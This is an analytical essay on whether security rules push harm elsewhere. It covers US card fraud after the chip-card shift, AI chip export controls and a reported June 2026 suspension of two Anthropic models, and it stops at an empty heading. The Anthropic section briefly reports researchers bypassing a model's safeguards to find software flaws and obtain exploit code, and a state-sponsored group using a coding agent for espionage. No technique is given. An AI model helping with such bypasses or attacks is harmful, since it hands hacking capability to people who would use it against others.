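*The Future of U.S. Fraud in a Post-EMV Environment* (King, 2019) reports that total British card fraud rose 55% between 2010 and 2017, from £365 million to £566 million. Fraud per £10,000 of spending fell slightly over the same years, from £7.40 to £7.00, so the whole increase came from people spending more on their cards. The rise between 2005 and 2008 probably includes much more displacement, meaning fraud that moved because the chips blocked it elsewhere, but online sales were growing then too.

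### US fraud before and after the rule

Remote payments rose from 9.6% of US debit card payments in 2009 to 34.4% in 2023, according to the Federal Reserve's *Regulation II (Debit Card Interchange Fees and Routing)*. The number of remote payments grew by about 18% a year between 2009 and 2019, with no obvious connection to chip cards.

*Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016* (Gerdes, Greene and Liu, 2018) measures card fraud in the year the rule took effect and the year after. The remote fraud rate for 2015 comes from the Federal Reserve's (2018) presentation of the same survey.

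| | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| In-person card fraud | $3.68 billion | $2.91 billion |
| Remote card fraud | $3.40 billion | $4.57 billion |
| In-person fraud per $10,000 spent | $12.17 | $9.34 |
| Remote fraud per $10,000 spent | $15.45 | $18.71 |

Chip payments rose from 3.2% to 26.4% of in-person card spending over the same period. In-person fraud fell by $0.77 billion, and remote fraud rose by $1.17 billion. If all $0.77 billion had moved online, it would explain two-thirds of the rise in remote fraud, but some of that rise would have happened without the rule.

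Remote spending, calculated by dividing fraud by the fraud rate, grew by about 11%, from $2.20 trillion to $2.44 trillion. At the 2015 fraud rate, that growth alone would have added $0.37 billion of fraud. The other $0.80 billion of the increase came from the higher rate.

The rate had also been rising before the rule. Data from Gerdes and colleagues show that remote fraud on debit cards rose by about $2.15 per $10,000 each year from 2012 to 2015. In a different set of Federal Reserve surveys, the increase was about $1.30 per $10,000 each year from 2013 to 2015. The next table is based on the assumption that one of these trends would have continued for another year.

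| Part of the rise in remote fraud, 2015–16 | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| More remote spending | $0.37 billion | 32% |
| Fraud rate rising as it had before | $0.32–0.52 billion | 27–45% |
| Left over, possibly displacement | $0.27–0.48 billion | 23–41% |

This calculation is rough because it applies a trend in debit card fraud to all cards. Remote fraud on credit cards had been rising more slowly, so the leftover part could be larger than the table shows. It could also include the effects of other causes, such as a new supply of stolen card numbers.

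### The closest thing to a test

No published study seems to properly separate the fraud that chip cards pushed online from the fraud that came with growing online sales. *Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates in the United States* (Hayashi, 2025) comes closest. It tracks the remote fraud rate on debit cards from 2011 to 2021, and using a rate removes the effect of growing sales. On the Visa, Mastercard and Discover networks, fraud rose from $14.30 per $10,000 in 2013 to $16.90 in 2015, before the chips could have had much effect. It then rose by less than $2 over the next two years and slightly more than $2 over the two after that. The rate did not rise faster after 2015, as it should have if the rule had pushed a lot of fraud online.

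The study is limited to debit cards and to surveys taken every two years. The 2018 Federal Reserve survey found that the remote debit rate rose by about $3 in 2016 alone, more than Hayashi found for 2015 to 2017 together. Either fraud jumped in 2016 and then partly receded, or the surveys measure slightly different things. Based on both kinds of evidence, displacement probably accounts for less than half of the rise in remote fraud, and possibly for very little of it.

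American Banker's *Common knowledge was wrong* reported that Visa and Mastercard also denied that chips had caused online fraud to spike. Both companies had an obvious interest in denying it. As evidence that the chips worked, they cited a 58% fall in fraud in one year at shops with chip terminals. In-person fraud overall fell by only 21% between 2015 and 2016, partly because thieves could still use copied magnetic stripes in shops without the terminals.

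Hayashi gives two reasons why the United States escaped the surge that other countries had. One is that thieves had less need to move online because American cards still had stripes and usually worked without a PIN. Counterfeit fraud on the main debit networks fell from $9.00 per $10,000 of in-person spending in 2015 to $6.60 in 2017, but was back at $9.10 by 2021. The Kansas City Fed suggests that card skimming, in which thieves hide a stripe reader in a cash machine or fuel pump, may partly explain the rebound. Fraud with lost or stolen cards almost tripled, from $1.60 to $4.50.

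The other reason is that online shopping had already grown large. When Britain introduced chips, there may have been too few online sales to justify spending much on protecting them. By 2015, American banks, networks and sellers had already bought several tools for detecting online fraud. But growth can also help thieves. In American Banker's *E-Commerce Surge Provides Cover for Fraud After EMV Shift*, Cherian Abraham, a payments adviser at the credit reporting company Experian, said that thieves were hiding among the larger number of online orders. This growth therefore had opposite effects on displacement, and the US figures suggest that the better defenses mattered at least as much as the extra cover.

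### Who paid

Shops that were slow to install chip terminals lost much more to fraud after October 2015. *The Initial Effects of EMV Migration on Chargebacks in the United States* (Hayashi, Markiewicz and Minhas, 2018) compared card processors' records for the years ending September 2014 and September 2016. Merchants' losses from in-person fraud rose from about $1 to almost $7 per $10,000 of sales. Chip payments cost them about 2 cents per $10,000, compared with $9.24 for magnetic-stripe payments. These added losses were mostly shifted from banks to merchants, since the overall fraud rate on stripe payments did not rise.

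Shops had to have new terminals certified before they could take chip payments, and the certifying companies may have served large retailers first. Some small and medium-sized shops had therefore bought the equipment but were still liable for counterfeit charges. A year after the rule took effect, only 29% of US merchants could accept chips, mainly because of certification delays, according to Global Security Mag's *Only 29% of merchants can accept chip cards, CNP fraud surging anyway*. Visa responded in 2016 by temporarily sparing shops from counterfeit charges under $25 and limiting how many charges banks could pass on for each account. Hayashi and colleagues sorted losses by type of shop, not size, so it isn't clear how much more small shops lost than large ones.

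Fuel stations had longer to adapt because replacing their equipment is expensive and complicated. Experian's *Chipping Away at EMV Myths* gives their original deadline as October 2017, and the networks later moved it to October 2020. In the year after the rule took effect for other shops, only about 1% of in-person card sales at fuel stations used a chip. Their fraud losses rose from $1.31 to $5.29 per $10,000. Hayashi and colleagues think that thieves were probably working harder to use copied magnetic stripes while they still could. The two years of data come from partly different processing companies, which may account for some of the fourfold increase, but probably not all of it.

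Something similar happened in Australia, where cash machines had until the end of 2016 to accept chips, two or three years longer than shops. King found that counterfeit fraud rose after the shops' deadlines and fell sharply in 2017.

Online sellers paid more for fraud as their share of sales grew. Merchants' share of debit card fraud losses rose from 38.3% in 2011 to 49.9% in 2023, and the Federal Reserve attributes much of this rise to the popularity of remote payments. The banks' share fell from 59.8% to 28.3% over the same period. These figures cover only the larger banks.

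Cardholders may have gained at first. *Estimating the Social Cost of Corporate Data Breaches* (2026) finds that victims' average out-of-pocket losses fell between 2014 and 2016, and suggests this was because fraud had moved to online purchases, which banks reimburse more readily. That explanation is plausible but untested, and any gain was temporary. By 2023 cardholders bore 21.8% of debit fraud losses, up from less than 2% in 2011.

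### Forecasting where fraud will go

In 2015 an analyst could have predicted that counterfeit fraud in shops would fall and that some thieves would move online, where sales were growing fastest. A security rule can push harm into a growing channel that it does not cover, and there is a similar worry that AI users will move to open-weight models after a closed one is restricted. But growth was a poor guide to where the most fraud would go. Fuel stations were not a growing business, yet their losses roughly quadrupled because their pumps still read magnetic stripes. An analyst who looked for the weakest protection would have expected fraud at the pumps as well as online.

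## US chip export controls and cheaper ways to train AI

Like the card networks' 2015 rule, US controls on AI chips leave a way around them. The controls restrict only computing power, and a developer can also get a better AI model by finding training methods that need less of it. Training methods had been improving quickly for about ten years when the controls began in October 2022.

### What the controls restrict

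Developers train AI models on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many simple calculations at once. The US company Nvidia dominates the GPU market. In October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which handles export controls, began requiring a license to send the most powerful GPUs to China.

The first rule covered a chip only if it met two conditions, according to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026). Its processing power, measured as trillions of calculations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number, had to reach 4,800. For example, a chip that does 300 trillion 16-bit calculations a second scores 4,800. The chip also had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia therefore slowed the connections on its restricted A100 and H100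 chips and sold the slower versions in China as the A800 and H800.

BIS closed this loophole a year later. The table lists the main changes since 2022. The later entries draw on *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, and ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026).

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
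| October 2022 | Chips with high processing power and fast connections need a license for China |
| October 2023 | The A800 and H800 need one too |
| December 2024 | Controls extend to high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need |
| January 2025 | The Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system |
| May 2025 | The Trump administration says it will not enforce that rule |
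| December 2025 | President Trump allows sales of Nvidia's H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the proceeds going to the US government |
| January 2026 | BIS starts to review H200 applications case by case |
| November 2026 | Data centers abroad that serve Chinese companies need a license for their chips, and BIS formally rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule |

By January 2025 the controls covered any chip that scored at least 4,800 for total processing performance, however slowly it connected to other chips, and many weaker chips that had a lot of processing power for their size. The best chip on sale in the United States was 23.6 times as powerful as the H20, Nvidia's best chip below the limits. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that allowing exports of the H200 cut this gap to 3.54 times, the same as under the original 2022 rule.

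Chinese companies can use chips they don't own by renting time on them in other countries. BIS (2026) gave this as the reason for its November rule. Exporters now need a license if they know that a data center will provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million points of processing power. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the limit is around 750 H100s. Most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand also need a license, because BIS worries that chips sent there will end up in China.

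### The falling cost of a given capability

Developers keep finding ways to train a model of a given ability with fewer calculations. The RAND commentary *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) estimates that the computing power needed for the same performance halved about every eight months over 12 years, a reduction of about 262,000-fold. Chips also improved, doubling their performance for the same price every two years. Training a program to label images with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. Most of this happened before the US export controls began in October 2022, so the controls did not start the trend.

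Better training methods limit how long the controls can keep a particular capability out of China. Suppose a Chinese and an American developer have the same number of chips, but the American's chips are 23.6 times as powerful. If nobody found better methods, the Chinese developer could match today's best American model only by getting more chips or training for far longer. If better methods cut the computing power needed by a factor of three each year, the Chinese developer could match it in about 2.9 years with the same chips. If the American's chips were 3.54 times as powerful, it would take about 1.2 years.

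American developers can use the cheaper training methods too, and will have built stronger models by the time Chinese developers match their earlier ones. So cheaper training weakens the controls as a way to deny China a specific dangerous capability, such as hacking, but weakens them much less as a way to keep the United States ahead. People who disagree about whether the controls work often have different goals in mind.

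### How much computing power new methods need

The controls might slow the trend toward cheaper training in China, since researchers need chips to test new methods. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates the computing power used for the experiments in the original papers on 36 improvements to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Each improvement was used in Llama 3, a model from the US company Meta, in DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, or in their predecessors.

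About half of the improvements would still have been possible if researchers had been limited either to eight H100 chips or to the number of calculations it took to train GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The inventors of the transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, trained each of their models on a single machine with eight much older chips. A quarter of the improvements took hardly any calculation to test because they do the same mathematics faster, though some of these needed many chips at once.

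Barnett concludes that export controls are unlikely to slow this kind of progress in rival countries, which probably have enough hardware already. I would give the figure of one half somewhat less weight than Barnett does, because it counts every improvement equally and some matter far more than others. It also leaves out failed experiments and much of the later testing of whether a method still works in a large model, which can take far more computing power than the original paper's experiments. On the other hand, researchers with few chips could have run smaller experiments or run them for longer.

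This result may also not hold in the future. The amount of hardware used to develop new methods has been growing about 2.1-fold a year. If that continues, the typical improvement in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s, and a tight limit on chips would matter much more.

### Two explanations of DeepSeek

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained V3, a model about as good as OpenAI's GPT-4, for $5.6 million. That figure covers only the final training run, not earlier experiments. A month later DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through problems step by step, and charged 4% of the price of OpenAI's equivalent. The Nasdaq fell more than 3% on January 27, 2025.

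Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argues that the controls helped cause DeepSeek's success. Chinese engineers focused on efficient training because they could not buy as many chips as they liked, while American companies could and so had less reason to use them carefully. It predicts that China will eventually make its own advanced chips and have better training methods as well. This is an example of induced innovation, which San tested with patents for harvesting machines.

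RAND attributes DeepSeek's results to good chips and a trend that was helping everyone. DeepSeek built a cluster of 10,000 A100s before the controls began. It said it trained V3 on H800s, which Nvidia could sell to China until October 2023. Training would have been much harder with only H20s, which have less than a sixth of the H100's computing power. RAND also points out that if a chip shortage produced better AI, small startups would be in the lead, but the leaders are companies that have spent enormous sums on chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has called the chip embargo the company's main constraint.

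OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, 21 months before DeepSeek released V3. By a rough calculation from RAND's rates, better methods would cut the computing power needed by a factor of about 6.2 over that period, and better chips would cut its price by a factor of about 1.8, so matching GPT-4 should have cost about an eleventh as much. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. An eleventh of $100 million is about $9 million, and DeepSeek reported $5.6 million. The two companies may have counted different things, so the difference between those two figures is not very informative, but the trend alone seems to account for most of the fall in cost.

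The best evidence for the Brookings view comes from Del Sozzo and colleagues, who report that DeepSeek used several techniques to make up for the H800's slow connections. Those connections were slow only because of the 2022 rule, and a company with H100s would have had less reason to do this work. The controls therefore probably influenced which problems DeepSeek's engineers worked on. But this doesn't show that the controls are speeding up Chinese AI as a whole, as Brookings suggests they may be, because the same engineers might have achieved more with better chips.

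### Copied code and efficiency research

*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) looked for a response across many developers instead of one company. It used data from GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Programmers who want to use or change a project there often make their own copy, called a fork. The study counted weekly forks around four US policy events: the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, the export controls of October 2022 and October 2023, and the December 2024 revision.

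Around these events, weekly forks (copies) of language model repositories rose by an average of 143 per thousand repositories among Chinese developers and 12 per thousand among US developers. The researchers made the same comparison for repositories unrelated to language models, to account for anything that affected all Chinese programming at the time. The difference between the countries was largest around the events that directly restricted chips.

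Jin and colleagues describe this as an association and do not claim that the controls caused it. One large problem is that they had to guess developers' locations from the time of day, counting a fork as Chinese if it happened in roughly the first 18 hours and as American if it happened later. If those hours are in Coordinated Universal Time, which GitHub's public records use, the "Chinese" forks include the whole European working day and the American morning.

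The timing also makes the December 2024 rule's effect hard to isolate. DeepSeek released V3 less than four weeks after the rule, and a famous new Chinese model would have led Chinese developers to copy more code even without it. The CHIPS Act mainly paid for chip factories in the United States, so it is an odd event to include in a test of restrictions on China.

To show that the controls caused the rise, researchers would need good reason to think that Chinese and US forks would have followed the same trend without them. They could start by using developers' real locations and checking that nothing similar happened around dates when no rule changed. A better test would compare Chinese labs with different exposure to the controls, as Clemens and colleagues compared states with different numbers of braceros. Labs that bought thousands of Nvidia chips before October 2022 lost less than labs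 that bought none. If scarcity was the cause, the labs without a stockpile should have turned to open models and efficient methods sooner.

Jin and colleagues also found that Chinese researchers wrote more papers, relative to Americans, on topics such as compressing models and running them on small devices. They compared each country's paper counts with its counts in the third quarter of 2022, but did not compare each topic's share of the country's AI research. Chinese AI research was growing quickly in general, so some of the apparent shift toward efficiency may just be that growth. The data also start in 2022, which leaves only a few quarters from before the controls.

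### Chinese-made chips

The controls also coincided with a second trend, the Chinese government's long effort to replace foreign chips. *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, published by the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that China has put an estimated $150 billion of public money into its chip industry since 2014. The government wanted domestic companies to supply 70% of the country's chips by the end of 2025, but they supplied about 30%. For years Chinese buyers had mostly preferred foreign products because they were better.

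The controls gave these buyers a reason to switch, since they might now suddenly lose a foreign supplier. Chinese companies made 10–15% of the chipmaking equipment sold in China before the controls, 25% in 2024 and 35% in 2025. The subsidies and controls seem to have reinforced each other. Subsidies alone had not persuaded many buyers, and without them there would have been fewer Chinese machines to buy when the controls arrived. California's tomato growers were in a similar position with their harvester in 1964. Still, CSIS does not estimate what the share would have been without the controls, and ten years of subsidies might have started to raise it anyway.

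### The position in late 2026

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Associated Press that the company had about 95% of the Chinese market before the controls (*Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China*, 2026). Huang has long lobbied for looser rules, so he has a reason to emphasize the loss. In the first half of 2026, Nvidia had 34% of China's market for data center AI chips and Huawei had 28%, according to figures from the research firm IDC (TechNode, *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%*, 2026). Nvidia shipped 678,000 chips, 44% fewer than a year earlier (China Money Network, *Huawei Gains Ground in China’s AI Chip Market, Nvidia’s Share Falls*, 2026). Chinese chipmakers together hold more than half the market, according to Li's *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (2026).

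Chinese companies' share of their home chip market can rise to half because Nvidia can't sell its best products there, even while the country remains short of computing power. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite an estimate that the production capacity of Chinese companies like Huawei was 5.3% of Nvidia's in 2025 and would fall to 2.2% in 2027, because Nvidia is growing faster.

Licensed sales of the H200 have mostly stalled, partly because of US policy and partly because Beijing has restricted imports to reduce China's dependence on American technology. The US government approved sales to 10 Chinese companies. Each company's license allows up to about 100,000 chips, most of which must stay outside mainland China. The first deliveries reached ByteDance and Tencent in August, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026).

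AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 of the chips by November, while about 600,000 were in Hong Kong pending Beijing's approval. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of the licensed chips in the quarter that ended on October 25. On November 17 it said it had stopped shipping them, without explaining why.

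Huang argues that banning all sales would push China to build up its own chip industry (ABC News, *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US*, 2026). The CSIS evidence partly supports this. But Beijing kept restricting imports after Washington relaxed its rules, so lifting the controls now would probably not win back the market Nvidia lost.

The controls have also never been a complete ban. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Huang admitted to Congress in December that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) says smuggling is reportedly widespread and names Malaysia and Singapore as alleged routes. Both are among the countries the November rule now covers.

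The best Chinese models are some months behind the best US ones, and many of them are open-weight. The simple calculation above, with equal numbers of chips, gave a delay of 1.2 to 2.9 years. Chinese developers could be closer than that because they have better chips than the rules imply, through stockpiles, smuggling and rented data centers, or because their own methods are better. They can also learn from what US companies publish. The smaller gap doesn't show that the controls failed, because nobody knows how large it would be if Chinese companies had been free to buy every chip they wanted since 2022.

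## The June 2026 suspension of two Anthropic models and cheap open-weight AI

In June 2026 the US government used the export law behind the chip controls to restrict who could use two of the American company Anthropic's finished models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Both models went offline worldwide for more than two weeks. Developers were already moving much of their work to cheap open-weight models, most of them Chinese. Traffic figures give little support to the conclusion, drawn by much of the press, that the order drove Anthropic's customers to Chinese models.

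### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted organizations that use it to defend computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws and, in one case, to get code showing how to exploit a flaw. The government learned of their report.

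On Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a license to give either model to any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

A second letter, on June 26, let certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. The government lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic had added a filter that it says blocks the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

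The two sides never agreed on how serious the problem was. According to Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that the technique made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic tested other models and found that several weaker ones, including the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Every model it tested could also reproduce the one piece of exploit code. Anthropic has an interest in this result, and the government did not publish its own evidence. But if the result is right, the order withdrew a capability that people could still get from an open-weight model the Commerce Department had no power to switch off.

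### Whether using a model counts as an export

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company privately that it now needs a license for something. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the department sends these letters fairly regularly to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, usually about particular customers.

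Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's briefing, lists the two legal grounds given in the letter to Anthropic. A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the Commerce Department require a license when an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence agencies in certain countries, including China and Russia.

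Neither ground had supported an order like this before. Even the AI Diffusion Rule, which the government never enforced, would have controlled the parameters of the most advanced closed models, not their use. Fable 5 users never receive the parameters, only answers over the internet. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, BIS told companies that using cloud software remotely is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which would hardly be necessary if BIS already had it. The letter also covered citizens of every foreign country, including close allies, although the military intelligence rule applies to only some countries.

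The government's best reply is probably that ordinary use of a model can leak some of its technology through distillation, in which a rival developer asks the model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares this with object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. An engineer can laboriously reconstruct some of the source code from object code, yet the export rules do not count giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as an export. It is hard to see why the rules should treat distillation more strictly.

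Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to the government. He argues that some of a model's answers could themselves count as controlled technology, for example if they contain information necessary for building hacking tools. That would justify blocking those answers, but it would justify cutting off all foreign users only if Anthropic's filters did not work, which is the point the two sides disputed.

On June 18, four Members of Congress (2026) asked the department what its criteria were and whether unrestricted models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability. On June 23, a customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. The government lifted the controls a week later, which probably leaves the legal question unsettled. The November rule on foreign data centers covered chips but not the use of models.

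### How rising hacking ability led to the order

AI models have become much better at hacking. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites tests by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre on a realistic simulated attack against a company. Over 18 months, the best public models went from making almost no progress to completing more than half of it. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a state-sponsored group had used its coding agent to do most of the work of spying on about thirty organizations. Known attacks have mostly exploited familiar weaknesses, such as outdated software, so the danger has grown more slowly for organizations with good basic security.

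Here a trend makes a shock more likely, as the growing number of machine operators does in the invented example. As models get better at hacking, each release gives officials more to worry about, and testers will nearly always find some way around a model's safeguards. Anthropic says it is probably impossible to build a model whose safeguards can't be bypassed. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argues that if one narrow bypass were enough to recall a model, companies could hardly release new ones.

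The trend doesn't explain why only Anthropic received a letter. The company had been in a dispute with the Pentagon, which labeled it a supply chain risk in February, and Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable hacking ability. But *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. So the security concern was probably real, though the dispute may have made the government quicker to use a formal order.

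Open-weight models also shorten the time such an order can be useful. In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, and the British and American government testing institutes had it attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. The leading American models completed an average of 28.5 steps, and Kimi K3 completed 17. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one attempt out of ten, while the strongest closed models did so in six or seven. Kimi K3 is clearly weaker, but no government can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable model is back*, points out that users can also strip away its safeguards.

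### Cheap models before the order

Fable 5 cost $50 per million output tokens, about 14 times as much as DeepSeek's V4 Pro at $3.48, according to *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026). DeepSeek's model was weaker, about level with the American models of February and March.

Many developers had already decided that cheap open-weight AI was good enough. OpenRouter, a platform that lets developers send requests to models from many companies, gives a rough picture of what they choose when switching is easy. OpenRouter's *DeepSeek V4 Is Earning Agentic Token Share* shows that American models handled about three-quarters of the platform's tokens in 2025. Chinese models had overtaken them by early June 2026, before the order. DeepSeek's share alone rose from 9% in January to 18% in June, mostly after it released V4 in April. Gordon reports that in the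 week of the order, the four most-used models all came from Chinese companies.

Price was a large part of this, though not always as large as the price lists suggest. According to the blog post *Quantitative Analysis*, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, uses about 42,000 tokens where OpenAI's GPT-5.5 uses about 16,000. A developer who switches therefore pays for 2.6 times as many tokens. Digital Today, a Korean technology news site, also links the gap between American and Chinese models to several US companies moving away from flat-rate subscriptions.

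An analyst who ignored the government entirely in May would therefore still have forecast that Chinese models would gain users over the summer.

### Weekly traffic on OpenRouter

*Quantitative Analysis* uses OpenRouter data to calculate each company's weekly share of prompt tokens, the text that users send to a model. The order came on the fourth day of the second week.

| | June 2–8 | June 9–15 | June 16–22 | June 23–29 |
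|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.7% | 17.6% |
| Google | 10.5% | 8.7% | 7.7% | 7.3% |
| OpenAI | 3.4% | 2.9% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| DeepSeek | 28.9% | 24.5% | 25.3% | 22.1% |
| MiniMax | 12.0% | 15.6% | 11.6% | 11.3% |
| Xiaomi | 12.3% | 14.3% | 14.3% | 15.1% |
| Tencent | 13.6% | 13.2% | 11.3% | 10.6% |
| GLM (Z.ai) | 0% | 0% | 4.7% | 6.7% |
| Five Chinese companies together | 66.8% | 67.6% | 67.2% | 65.8% |

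The five Chinese companies' combined share, shown in the last row, was 66.8% in the first week and 65.8% in the last, so Chinese models as a group gained nothing. GLM gained 6.7 points, almost the same as the 6.8 that DeepSeek lost. These figures make it hard to believe the blog post's conclusion that GLM took Anthropic's share. Some Anthropic users may have moved to GLM while DeepSeek users moved elsewhere, but the simplest explanation is that people who already used cheap Chinese models tried a new one.

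The size of Anthropic's loss depends on the starting week. Its share of traffic fell 3.1 percentage points from its peak in the second week, when Fable 5 launched, but only 1.5 points from the week before. Total traffic grew from about 24 trillion to 32 trillion tokens a week, so Anthropic handled about 5.6 trillion tokens in the last week of June, up from 4.6 trillion in the first, even with its newest model switched off.

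### The launch of GLM-5.2 in the same week

Z.ai opened GLM-5.2 to developers on June 16, four days after the order, according to OpenRouter's *Z.ai* page for the model. Any comparison of early June with late June therefore reflects the effects of both the order and the launch.

The daily figures in *Quantitative Analysis* help to separate the effect of the suspension from that of GLM-5.2's arrival, because for three days Fable 5 was unavailable and GLM-5.2 was not yet on the platform. The figures can be arranged like the table of a hundred firms.

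| GLM prompt tokens per day | Before GLM-5.2 | After GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| No order | About 63 billion (June 2–12) | Not observed in June |
| Order in force | 36–50 billion (June 13–15) | About 330 billion (June 22–30) |

Traffic to GLM's older model, GLM-5.1, fell in those three days. It should have risen at least a little if users had rushed from Fable 5 to Chinese models in general. This is weak evidence, because two of the days were a weekend, when traffic would normally be lower, and users may have needed longer to react. It still suggests that the order alone sent few people to GLM.

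The size of the interaction effect depends on the empty cell, GLM-5.2's daily traffic without the order. If GLM-5.2 would have reached 300 billion tokens a day anyway, the effect is close to zero. If it would have reached only 100 billion, most of its growth needed both events. Daily traffic for July, when developers could use both models, would give a rough estimate, though it would include users who switched in June and stayed. The July ranking is a small hint. *The AI ‘death zone’ is here* (Minevich, 2026) reports that Chinese models took all five top places on OpenRouter that month, and none came from Z.ai.

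Fable 5's users could also return to Claude Opus 4.8, which stayed available and was an easier option than any Chinese model. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, and most of its users had been using Opus 4.8 the week before. Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026), which covers a similar platform, shows that Fable 5 had reached 22 requests for every 100 sent to Opus 4.8 when the order arrived. That is fast growth for a new model, but few companies can have rebuilt their products around it by then.

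### How far to trust the shares

OpenRouter's own analysis ends on June 14, so it cannot confirm what happened after the order. It confirms that Chinese models were ahead beforehand, but it puts DeepSeek at 18–20% of tokens in early June, while the blog post gives 28.9% and then 24.5%.

The blog post counts 24 trillion and 29 trillion tokens in the first two weeks, while Digital Today gives OpenRouter's totals for roughly the same weeks as 44.6 trillion and 47.1 trillion. Part of the difference is that OpenRouter counts the tokens in a model's answers as well as those in the prompts, but that is unlikely to explain all of it. The shares of the eight companies in the blog post's table also add up to 99.8% of traffic in the first week, although OpenRouter carries models from many others, including Moonshot and Alibaba. The blog post has probably left out a good deal of traffic, which would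 make every share too high.

The zeros for GLM are also wrong, or at least misleading. GLM-5.1's 63 billion tokens a day come to nearly 2% of the blog post's weekly total, so the row seems to count only GLM-5.2. The size of the weekly changes is therefore uncertain, but none of this makes it more likely that Chinese models gained from the order.

OpenRouter's customers chose a platform designed for switching between models, so they should react more strongly to an order like this than a bank or hospital contracted to one supplier. The small movement on OpenRouter suggests an even smaller one elsewhere, at least in the first weeks.

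### Spending

Token counts overstate how important cheap models are to the companies that sell them. On Vercel's platform in June, open-weight models handled 29% of tokens, up from 11% in April, but accounted for less than 4% of spending. Anthropic handled 32% of tokens and received 61% of spending. At list prices, a token sent to Anthropic cost customers about 14 times as much as one sent to an open-weight developer. Anthropic's share of spending was down from 65% in May, but about the same as in April. The June figures cover the whole month, so they don't separate the days before the order from those after it.

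The broadest evidence comes from Ramp, which tracks what its business customers spend on AI. *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the share of AI-buying firms that paid for platforms serving open models rose from 4.5% in January to 6.1% in July. In July, the month after the order, Anthropic's share of businesses still rose by 1.1 percentage points to 43.5%, while OpenAI's rose by about 0.2 points to 39.7%. Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian, wrote that the growth of open models had not yet reduced spending on either company.

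The 1.6-point rise took place over six months, and the order was in force for less than three weeks of that time. Some of the rise may have come after June 12, but figures for only two dates can't show whether it did. The companies Nolan names seem to have had other reasons for switching. Thomson Reuters moved document review from Claude to its own model, built on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen. Its technology chief said companies don't need ever larger and more expensive models to get useful results.

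Price seems to have limited Fable 5 more than the order did. After it came back, it made up only 6% of the tokens businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of what they spent on the company's models. Kharazian thinks this is because businesses won't pay extra for the best model when a cheaper one is good enough. The stricter filter may also have put some users off.

### Fallback suppliers

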